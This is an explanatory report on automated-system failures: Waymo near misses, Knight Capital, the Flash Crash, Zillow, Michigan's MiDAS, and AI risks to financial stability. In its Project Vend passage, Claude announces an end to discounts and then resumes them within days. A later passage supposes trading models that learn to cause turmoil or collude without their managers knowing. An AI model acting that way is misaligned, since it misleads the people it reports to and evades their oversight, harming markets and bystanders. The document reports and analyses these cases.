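Nearly all these events were near misses. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and Bot Mutiny found no report of it hurting a child. Still, one passenger, Elliot Slade, was terrified when his car sped up among construction signs and lights in May. He recalled saying "We're dead" to his fiancée, in an interview with CBS News.

Counting near misses lets engineers act earlier and check a repair sooner. If one dangerous pass in 100 ends in a collision, engineers who count only collisions need 100 times as many miles to get the same evidence. For a near miss that happens once per million miles, that means 300 million miles without a collision instead of three million without a near miss. Waymo's point that nobody was hurt on US 101 matters for judging the harm so far, but it is almost no evidence about whether the June repair worked.

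Authorities reacted at very different speeds. Four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). But NHTSA's query into the school-bus fix came almost a year after the fix was completed. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days after the incident near Burlingame. Koopman welcomed this, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV.

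Restrictions on self-driving cars can also put people at risk. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, and some of its passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers, who crash more often on the same streets. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Education Week cites an estimate of 42 million nationwide. When Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall, it considered how often human drivers do this.

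That comparison is a reasonable argument against taking every Waymo car off the road, but a weaker one against a restriction aimed at the fault. The DMV's ban still allows the cars on city streets, where their safety record is strong. Austin's demand was broader, covering all driving for eight hours a day, but Waymo could have offered to keep its cars away from school-bus routes at those times. Unlike a child's death, such a restriction is reversible if the danger turns out to be small.

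A restriction makes the repair harder to check, because cars that stay off freeways encounter no freeway construction. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. A specialist will often take over before a car reaches the cones, so no incursion will be recorded. Engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done next and count the takeover as a failure if it would have driven in. The DMV has asked Waymo to demonstrate that its corrections are effective, but has not published how many construction zones the cars would have to handle correctly to prove it.

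## How have automated systems failed in trading, pricing and public benefits?

Four failures outside driving are unusually well documented. Two did their damage within an hour, and the other two became clear only after months or years. Probably only Zillow's house-buying business relied on machine learning, although nobody has published the programs that most traders ran in the Flash Crash.

| Case | What made the decisions | Damage | Time until something stopped it |
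|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Ordinary software | Over $460 million | About 45 minutes |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A selling program with a fixed rule, and other traders' undisclosed programs | A fall of about 1,000 points in the Dow Jones index, mostly reversed within 20 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | A pricing model, probably machine-learned, and staff | $304 million, with about $250 million more expected | Up to four months |
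| MiDAS, 2013 to 2015 | Fixed rules | Tens of thousands of false findings of fraud | About 22 months |

### Knight Capital: old code on one server

A software mistake cost Knight Capital more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight was a US stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

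The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It has to count the shares bought so far and stop at 1,000. Knight's router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which then had no way to stop. The flaw did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

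In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the setting started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

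Power Peg processed 212 small orders from ordinary investors that morning. In response, the router sent out millions of orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million for each original order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Its loss came from these positions. Other investors were affected too. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

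Senior staff noticed a problem when the market opened, because a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the position exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic limit might have cut off the router almost immediately. Knight instead relied on people watching a monitoring tool that sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where each had come from.

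The engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They understandably suspected the newly installed code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so further customer orders activated it there too. As with the Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, a response based on a wrong diagnosis made the harm worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

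From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss. This is easy to say in hindsight, and 97 emails may not stand out in a busy firm's inbox. Still, an error on the first morning of a new release, in a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, should have puzzled anyone who opened one of the emails.

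An earlier failure was probably the better warning. In October 2011, Knight left test data in one of its systems after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the system used the data to quote prices on Monday. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out large numbers of wrong orders. A narrow patch to a self-driving car has the same weakness. In Knight's compliance reviews, staff likewise listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

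Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost the firm.

### The Flash Crash: a selling program and its feedback

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of it within the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report's central passages and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

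According to the regulators' staff, the trigger was a sale of E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. Share prices had been falling and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a large mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

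Tying sales to volume is sensible in a calm market, where heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program might sell 900 in the next. If the firms that buy them quickly resell to each other, volume might double to 20,000. The program would then sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to own the contracts.

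Many of the first buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and avoid holding large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms and similar intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. So they could not absorb the sale for long. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

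The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., traders' standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Some individual shares were still falling. Many small investors had placed *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price falls below a chosen level. The falling prices triggered these orders when hardly anyone was left to buy. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes, and Apple's briefly traded for almost $100,000.

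The fund's program followed its instructions exactly, but its designers had left out the price, the one input that would have made it slow down. The program used a fixed rule and no machine learning. Outsiders have not seen the other programs active that day, so they don't know whether any of them used machine learning.

People noticed the crash as it happened, but the regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their explanation. Economists and prosecutors have since disagreed about it. In April 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, of helping to cause the crash by *spoofing*. A spoofer places large orders, intending to cancel them before anyone accepts, to mislead other traders about how many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016),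 and later received a year of home detention.

The plea is weak evidence about what caused the crash. Sarao had faced charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, so he had good reason to make a deal whatever effect his orders had on the market. Even after his conviction, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

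The best argument against blaming Sarao comes from Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title. They examined both waiting orders and completed trades in the E-mini market, to the nearest millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders piled up in a way consistent with his spoofing, but at prices well away from the current one. On the days they studied, such distant orders had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the fund's sale in an already nervous market was enough to explain it. But they acknowledged that they couldn't rule him out, because some trading programs may have been watching those distant orders and withdrawn from the market in response.

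The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by rushing to trade ahead of slower participants. In the summary of the published version, they claimed only that the firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Both could be true, since a pattern that does no harm on a normal day may worsen a fall in prices when buyers are scarce.

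These findings are not fully independent of the official account. The regulators' staff based part of it on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' work, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Support from Aldrich and colleagues is stronger evidence for the official account because they worked outside the agency and used more detailed data.

It isn't even certain what ended the crash. The five-second pause is the obvious candidate because it came just before the recovery, but the labelling of late trade reports may also have helped. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were reaching the market increasingly late. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because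 they couldn't trust the data and come back when the label explained the problem, or heavy trading may simply have caused the delays. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the pause may have been needed for the labels to be corrected.

### Zillow Offers: a loss that appeared on resale

Zillow, a US property-listing company, started buying, renovating and reselling houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. To make money, it had to forecast what each house would sell for months later. Companies in this business use algorithms and machine learning to buy and sell homes, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. Zillow combined an algorithm with the judgement of its own pricing analysts.

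In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. It also forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had yet to buy. It had presumably already agreed to buy these, since it had stopped signing new purchase contracts in October.

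Zillow could check its forecast of a house's price only when it resold the house. It was buying about 105 houses a day. If four months pass between buying a house and reselling it, a company buying at that rate will have bought more than 12,000 others before it learns whether it overpaid for the first. A shortage of renovation capacity made the wait longer, and Zillow reported that it had pushed a number of sales into the next quarter. This delayed both the income and the evidence of the pricing problem.

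When Zillow paused buying homes in October 2021, it cited a backlog and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later, its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Both problems were real, but the public statements don't show when managers understood the forecasting problem.

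Buying many houses protects a company only from forecasting errors that are independent of each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, which is about $400,000 each. Suppose its forecasts were typically wrong by 5%, or $20,000, but were too low as often as too high. Over 9,680 houses, the errors would mostly cancel out, leaving a total error of around $2 million. If every forecast were 5% too high, the total would be about $194 million. A model that misjudges where the whole market is heading makes this second type of error. It is a common-cause failure because one mistake affects every house, just as a shared fault can affect every car in a fleet.

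A company that buys houses can lose money even if its pricing model's errors balance, because homeowners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, three-quarters of the houses it buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average. Testing the model on all houses would not reveal this overpayment.

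It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss came from the model and how much from its managers. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises the claims of investors who sued the company. They allege that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors by early 2021, so it started "Project Ketchup", under which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%.

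Zillow's $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house it bought that quarter. Managers allegedly raised offers by up to 7%, which is $28,000 on a $400,000 house. If they had added the full 7% to every offer, their decisions could explain most of the loss, but the average increase could have been much smaller. The housing market was also changing quickly, and Zillow decided that it was too hard to forecast prices more than about six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

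Zillow and the investors each have an interest in their explanation. Blaming an unpredictable market makes the loss look like bad luck, while the investors need to show that managers misled them. In *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed most of the investors' claims to go ahead but did not decide whether the allegations were true. If they are, Zillow's managers may have misread a warning when owners turned down the algorithm's offers. The refusals could have meant that the offers were too low, or that competitors were paying too much.

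Zillow detected the failure within about four months for houses it bought from July onwards. That is fast for a diffuse failure, largely because every house eventually gets a price. Zillow could also have compared its forecasts with the sale prices of houses it had not bought. A lender can't check its refusals this way because it can't observe whether the applicants would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem.

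### MiDAS: unanswered questions treated as fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS to detect fraud. The system looked for contradictions between people's benefit claims and other records, such as wages reported by employers. Its fraud findings came from fixed rules rather than machine learning. The federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) described these rules as "logic trees".

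One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year. Suppose a worker earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. Her employer reported $6,500 for the quarter. The rule divided this by 13 weeks to get $500 a week, so she appeared to have been working the whole time she claimed benefits. The averaging alone made her honest claim seem to contradict her employer's correct report.

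MiDAS then sent the person a short questionnaire, which included a question on whether she had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people no longer checked once they stopped claiming benefits. If she did not answer within ten days, the system automatically found that she had committed fraud. She had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

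Under this procedure, the system found people guilty when information was missing. It could not distinguish someone who never saw the questionnaire from someone who had no defence. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and 93% of them were wrong. A wider review in 2017 reversed about 85% of 40,195 fully automatic findings and about 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Human involvement seems to have helped, although staff may have handled different types of cases, and an error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by honest mistake.

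Claimants and their lawyers recognised the problem long before the agency accepted it. They filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that summer, about 22 months after MiDAS started. The first review's results did not come out until late 2016. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state, which agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

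The appeals could have revealed the fault much earlier, but the agency received each one as a dispute about one person. To find the fault, someone would have had to count how often fraud findings were overturned and ask why. The agency also had reason to be pleased with the system, because more fraud findings looked like better enforcement and brought in penalties.

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. When the figures differed, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. The method used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and it fails for anyone whose income varies. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully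 claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. The warnings were clearer than in Michigan. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not challenge these rulings in court, where a judgment would have been public, and kept using the method for more than two years.

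### Have AI agents caused similar losses?

No loss caused by an AI agent trading, making payments or setting prices in 2025 or 2026 seems to be as well documented as these four cases. Agents based on language models can already do all of these things, so the lack of documented cases may be partly because companies have to disclose so little. A trading firm that loses a few million dollars because of a faulty agent can often keep the details private.

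A convincing report of an agent's failure would need a record of the agent's instructions and actions, and of any human approval. Without that record, it is hard to tell an agent's own mistake from an attack on it. If a thief steals the password to an agent's account and transfers its money, the loss results from an ordinary security failure, but if the thief persuades the agent to make the transfer, the agent's judgement has failed too.

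The best-documented example is Project Vend, a small experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were almost all of the shop's customers. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claude announced a plan to end them but was offering them again within days.

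The loss was only a few hundred dollars, and Anthropic was watching for mistakes, so the test is poor evidence of how often agents fail in real businesses. The model was also several generations older than those available in late 2026. But the mistake would have been easy to detect, because each sale below cost was visible in the shop's records as soon as it happened, whereas Zillow had to wait months for a resale price.

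## How far does the comparison between cars and finance hold?

Knight Capital's runaway orders and Waymo's school-bus fault began in much the same way, when new software set off an older feature with unforeseen results. Hilary Allen argues in *Driverless Finance* (2020), and in a 2022 book of the same name, that governments should be as cautious about automated finance as they are about self-driving cars. Allen is a law professor at American University who once worked for the US commission that investigated the 2007–2009 financial crisis. She is concerned about *financial stability*, the ability of banks and markets to keep lending, investing and making payments after a shock. Her argument covers programs that follow fixed rules, but machine learning worries her more.

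### Allen's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The public expects companies to take precautions with driverless cars, such as extensive testing before sale, even though nobody knows exactly how likely or severe the accidents will be.
2. A financial collapse also does grave harm to bystanders. Past crises have increased unemployment, poverty and crime, damaged people's health and led to early deaths.
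3. Complex algorithms can make a collapse more likely or more severe, because they make the financial system faster and harder to understand, and may lead many firms to act alike.
4. Regulators should therefore take precautions with these algorithms too, before they contribute to a crisis.

Allen uses "precaution" to mean erring on the side of avoiding serious harm when its nature and probability are uncertain. She wants regulators to presume that precautions are worth taking, and to get involved while companies are still developing the algorithms. For example, regulators could require every financial algorithm to allow for unlikely but disastrous events, or approve algorithms before companies use them. She doesn't ask companies to prove that an algorithm is safe, which she thinks is probably impossible.

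The first premise describes what people expect more accurately than what they have received. Uber tested its cars in Arizona without a safety division and with little state oversight, and Allen herself cites the view that US rules for driverless cars may not be cautious enough. The second premise is hard to dispute.

The third matters most, and in 2020 it had the least evidence. Allen acknowledged that many of the new businesses were too small to threaten the financial system and that none had been through a crisis. Her four examples were automated investment advice, online lending, high-frequency trading and digital tokens. Only high-frequency trading had a record of market-wide trouble, including a disputed role in the Flash Crash, and most of its programs followed rules that people had written.

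Allen expects worse from machine learning because of how it handles edge cases. A self-driving car may react to an unusual scene in a way no human driver would, and engineers may struggle to explain why. She expects the same of a machine-learned trading program in an unusual market, of which a financial crisis is an extreme example.

### The objections and Allen's answers

In a review published by the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, the reviewer objects that Allen's book describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is. The book opens with an imagined official report on a crisis in 2031, in which a large bank's subsidiary feeds data from cryptocurrency markets into a trading program and the bank needs a bailout. Allen also suggests that bad publicity might start a run on Venmo, a payment app whose balances federal deposit insurance does not protect.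 The reviewer would make the lack of insurance clear to Venmo's customers and let them choose whether to risk leaving their money there.

This addresses the risk to customers but not Allen's concern for bystanders. If a run on one payment company spread to others, people who had never used the app would suffer. But the reviewer is right that Allen needs a reason to think it would spread.

Allen answers, as quoted in the review, that "we can't assign a value to avoiding that future crisis" and that regulation is worth pursuing if it is even partly successful. The first point is fair, but the second goes too far because it would justify almost any rule at any cost. If a crisis would cost $3 trillion and a rule lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points a year, the rule is worth about $3 billion a year. It would be worth adopting if it cost $1 billion a year, but not if it cost $10 billion.

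Precaution may also keep useful tools off the market. Automated advisers offer low-cost advice to people with little to invest, and online lenders can approve borrowers whom banks would turn away. Allen favours a licensing system, proposed by the law professor Saule Omarova, in which regulators would review new products before they could be sold. They would examine each product's economic purpose, institutions' capacity to handle it, and its effects on the whole financial system. The Cato reviewer would rather leave these judgements to the market and doubts that officials would make them well. In the reviewer's opinion, the Office of Financial Research, a US agency that Allen wants to turn into a centre of expertise, had achieved little in a decade with a budget of $75 million a year.

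Self-driving cars support this objection. If regulators had demanded proof of safety before Waymo carried passengers, its cars would have been kept off the road. They have since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

Allen replies that a tool's usefulness is also a reason for care. If an online lender serves people whom banks neglect, and then fails, its customers may have nowhere else to borrow. She also thinks it is dangerous to wait for a failure before acting. A business can quickly grow from too small to matter to too big to fail, and by then the industry has more power to resist new rules and its technology is harder to change. Allen acknowledges that her article does not weigh costs and benefits evenly, because other people had already written plenty about the benefits.

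These replies are a good argument for regulators to talk to developers early, which takes little effort, but a weaker one for approving every algorithm in advance. Advance approval could even backfire if firms all copied the few designs that had already passed.

### Six points of comparison

Allen uses cars mainly to argue that precaution is reasonable. Whether the practical lessons of self-driving cars also apply to finance depends on more specific similarities:

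| Point | Does the comparison hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm visible? | Partly | Every trader can see a market crash, but an overpriced loan looks like any other loan. |
| Does the victim know? | Weakly | A person hit by a car usually knows it, but a worker who loses his job in a recession may never learn that trading programs made it worse. |
| How soon does ground truth arrive? | Weakly | A car's sensors show within seconds where a pedestrian went, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. |
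| Can the harm be reversed? | Weakly | Nobody can undo a death, but a company or government can often repay lost money. |
| Do other actors adapt to the system? | Hardly at all | Other drivers seldom gain by defeating a car's predictions, but traders make money by anticipating each other. |
| Are errors correlated? | Mostly | Cars in a fleet share software and financial firms may share models, but firms that sell together also push down the price for one another. |

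The first three answers depend more on the type of failure than on the industry. Knight Capital's failure was visible within minutes, much like a car crash, while Michigan's false fraud findings were spread across many people.

The fourth difference is a reason to be less cautious in some cases. A regulator can reasonably let a firm take risks with its own money that it would never let a car company take with a child's life. This reasoning doesn't apply to a crisis that puts thousands of people out of work, or to a false accusation that bankrupts someone.

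### Prices change when models trade on them

A car's prediction of a bend in the road doesn't change the bend, and few people have any reason to make the prediction fail. Pedestrians and other drivers do respond to what the car does, and some pedestrians may learn to step out in front of cars that always stop.

In a market, trading on a prediction can remove the pattern it is based on. Suppose a model finds that a share costing $100 on Thursdays usually rises to $102 on Fridays. The first fund to use the model buys on Thursday and makes 2%. As other funds find the pattern and do the same, they push up Thursday's price until hardly any gain is left, and the model's prediction no longer holds.

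*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) applies this reasoning to the authorities that supervise banks and markets, using two ideas from economics. The *Lucas critique* holds that how people make decisions depends on the policies they live under, so a forecast based on past behaviour may fail when the policy changes. *Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. For example, a regulator may notice that banks with plenty of easily sold assets rarely fail, and require every bank to hold a minimum amount. Banks then have a reason to buy whatever counts towards the minimum, even if it would be hard to sell in a panic. The amount a bank holds may then no longer distinguish safe banks from unsafe ones.

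Danielsson and Uthemann also distinguish *exogenous risk*, which analysts can estimate from past prices, from *endogenous risk*, which comes from how market participants react to each other. Suppose ten funds own the same bond, and each has a program that sells its whole holding if the price falls by 5%. One fund selling alone would lower the price by another 1%. Each fund tests its program on past prices, finds that it limits losses, and approves it. When the price does fall by 5%, all ten programs sell, and the price falls by roughly another 10%. No fund could have found this danger by testing its own program on past prices, because they include no day when all ten sold at once.

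If one self-driving car misjudges a pedestrian, its mistake doesn't normally make the next car's mistake more harmful. The San Francisco power cut was an exception, because every Waymo car that asked for help lengthened the wait for the others. Such interactions are normal in finance, so a program can pass every test on its own and still be dangerous when it runs alongside other firms' programs.

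More intelligent software would not necessarily solve the problem. In a bank run, each depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. Even fully rational participants can end up in this situation, so Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems dealing with each other to face it too.

### Crises are too rare and too different to learn from

According to Danielsson and Uthemann, a typical member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, is in a systemic financial crisis one year out of 43. By the rule of three, a country would need about 129 years without a crisis to show with 95% confidence that a new policy had made crises less frequent. If all 38 countries adopted the policy and their crises were independent, they could collect the same evidence in less than three and a half years. But crises spread from country to country, as in 2008, so 38 countries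 provide far less evidence than 38 independent trials. Allen and her critics are therefore very unlikely to settle their argument with crisis statistics.

The few past crises also make poor training data because each differed in its details. Danielsson and Uthemann find the same three weaknesses behind all of them: heavy borrowing, a rush to safety when trouble starts, and a financial system so opaque that firms stop trusting each other. These are too general for a regulator to know which figures to watch. Before 2008, risky mortgages were bundled into complex securities, and banks kept some of these on their own books with poor estimates of the risk. This was clearly an important route for losses in hindsight, but at the time it was one of a vast number of possible signals. A system that raised an alarm about all of them would produce mostly false alarms, as the monitors in self-driving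 cars do.

A car company has a similar problem with rare events, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week keeps producing new evidence about roads that change slowly. Engineers can also recreate a crash on a test track, while regulators can't rerun the 2008 financial crisis with today's banks, rules and trading programs.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the worst crises are unforeseeable by definition, because authorities would have prevented any crisis they saw coming. This seems too strong, since officials can see a danger but lack the power or political support to act. The researchers themselves note that lobbying and politics influence policy.

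They are much more optimistic about routine supervision, such as detecting fraud or checking how a bank manages its everyday risks. Data are plentiful, the rules change slowly, and a single mistake does little harm. Methods that work for cars, such as counting near misses and comparing failure rates before and after a repair, should transfer best to this kind of work.

### How shared models could make firms act alike

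A common-cause failure in a fleet of cars starts with one company's software, but in finance, competing firms could end up with the same fault by buying AI from the same supplier. Danielsson and Uthemann expect few suppliers, because AI companies need a lot of computing power, data and skilled staff, and the largest companies can spread these costs over the most customers.

If many lenders build on the same open-source component or data library, an undetected error in it could make them all underestimate the same risk, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). They would lend too much to the wrong borrowers, take losses at the same time, and then all cut back on lending. The Bank compares this to the years before 2008, when firms collectively mispriced risk without modern AI.

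When lenders share a model, an error can also lead all of them to refuse the same applicant. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all five refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five could refuse one in ten.

Trading firms could act alike even without a common supplier. They might train different models on the same data, or converge on similar designs because those designs make money. If prices fell, the firms might then all try to sell the same assets at once. The Bank also considers two dangers that are more speculative. A trading model might learn to cause turmoil because turmoil is profitable, or several models might learn to collude without their managers knowing.

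Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a regulator relying on the same AI system as the firms it supervises may discover that system's weakness only once a crisis has begun. They recommend that regulators also use systems from other suppliers, trained on different data. This should help, although systems trained on the same financial history may still miss the same unprecedented event.

AI could also make firms less alike. The Bank points out that better analysis might help heavily indebted investors prepare for a fall in prices, and that investment managers could offer clients more closely tailored portfolios. Widely available open-source models may limit the power of a few suppliers, though they won't help if everyone chooses the same model.

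### What had happened by late 2026

Six years after Allen's article, her third premise still had no clear example involving modern AI. Firms had failed together for other reasons, as in the Flash Crash and in July 2024, when a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disrupted computers worldwide, affecting some banking and payment services. The CrowdStrike outage was an ordinary software failure, but it showed how far one supplier's mistake can spread.

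Financial firms were already using AI in important decisions. In April 2025, the Bank of England reported that insurers widely used it for pricing, some banks used it in lending, and trading firms used established methods such as decision trees to improve their forecasts. Trading models that acted autonomously did not yet appear to be widely used.

A year later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach, which Allen had warned against. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden rejected the charge and pointed to the Bank's surveys, guidance and work on simulations. But the Bank expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly",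 according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*.

Breeden went further in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the end of June. She said that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything they do. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes this as her first signal that AI agents needed their own rules. She also warned, as quoted by Computer Weekly, that agents might amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers.

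Later that year, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, published a survey of how financial firms used agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main results:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
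| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

These percentages are based on the firms that answered the full survey, and a firm could report more than one use. They don't measure how much money the agents control, so one large bank with an autonomous trading agent could matter more than a hundred small firms that use agents to answer emails.

In November 2026, the Bank still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. But its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups. It also warned that shared technologies and suppliers were linking financial firms more closely. The incidents are evidence that agents can misbehave, but a market destabilised by such behaviour remains a hypothetical scenario.

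### What simulations can add

Researchers have begun to let AI agents invest in simulated markets rather than wait for a series of real AI-driven crises to study. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) replaced the investors in a simplified mutual fund with AI agents. Each agent chose whether to withdraw its money, given that the others' withdrawals could hurt those who stayed.

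In the study, agents that used *Q-learning*, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward, coordinated closely but were prone to extreme runs on the fund. Language models, which reasoned from a description of the situation, ran on the fund less often, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict.

The result suggests that the danger of herding depends on how an agent makes decisions, so a regulator would need to know more than whether a firm uses AI. Language models are not necessarily safer, because unpredictable agents are hard to supervise. A simplified fund also leaves out much of what happens in a real market, such as competing firms redesigning their agents after each loss.

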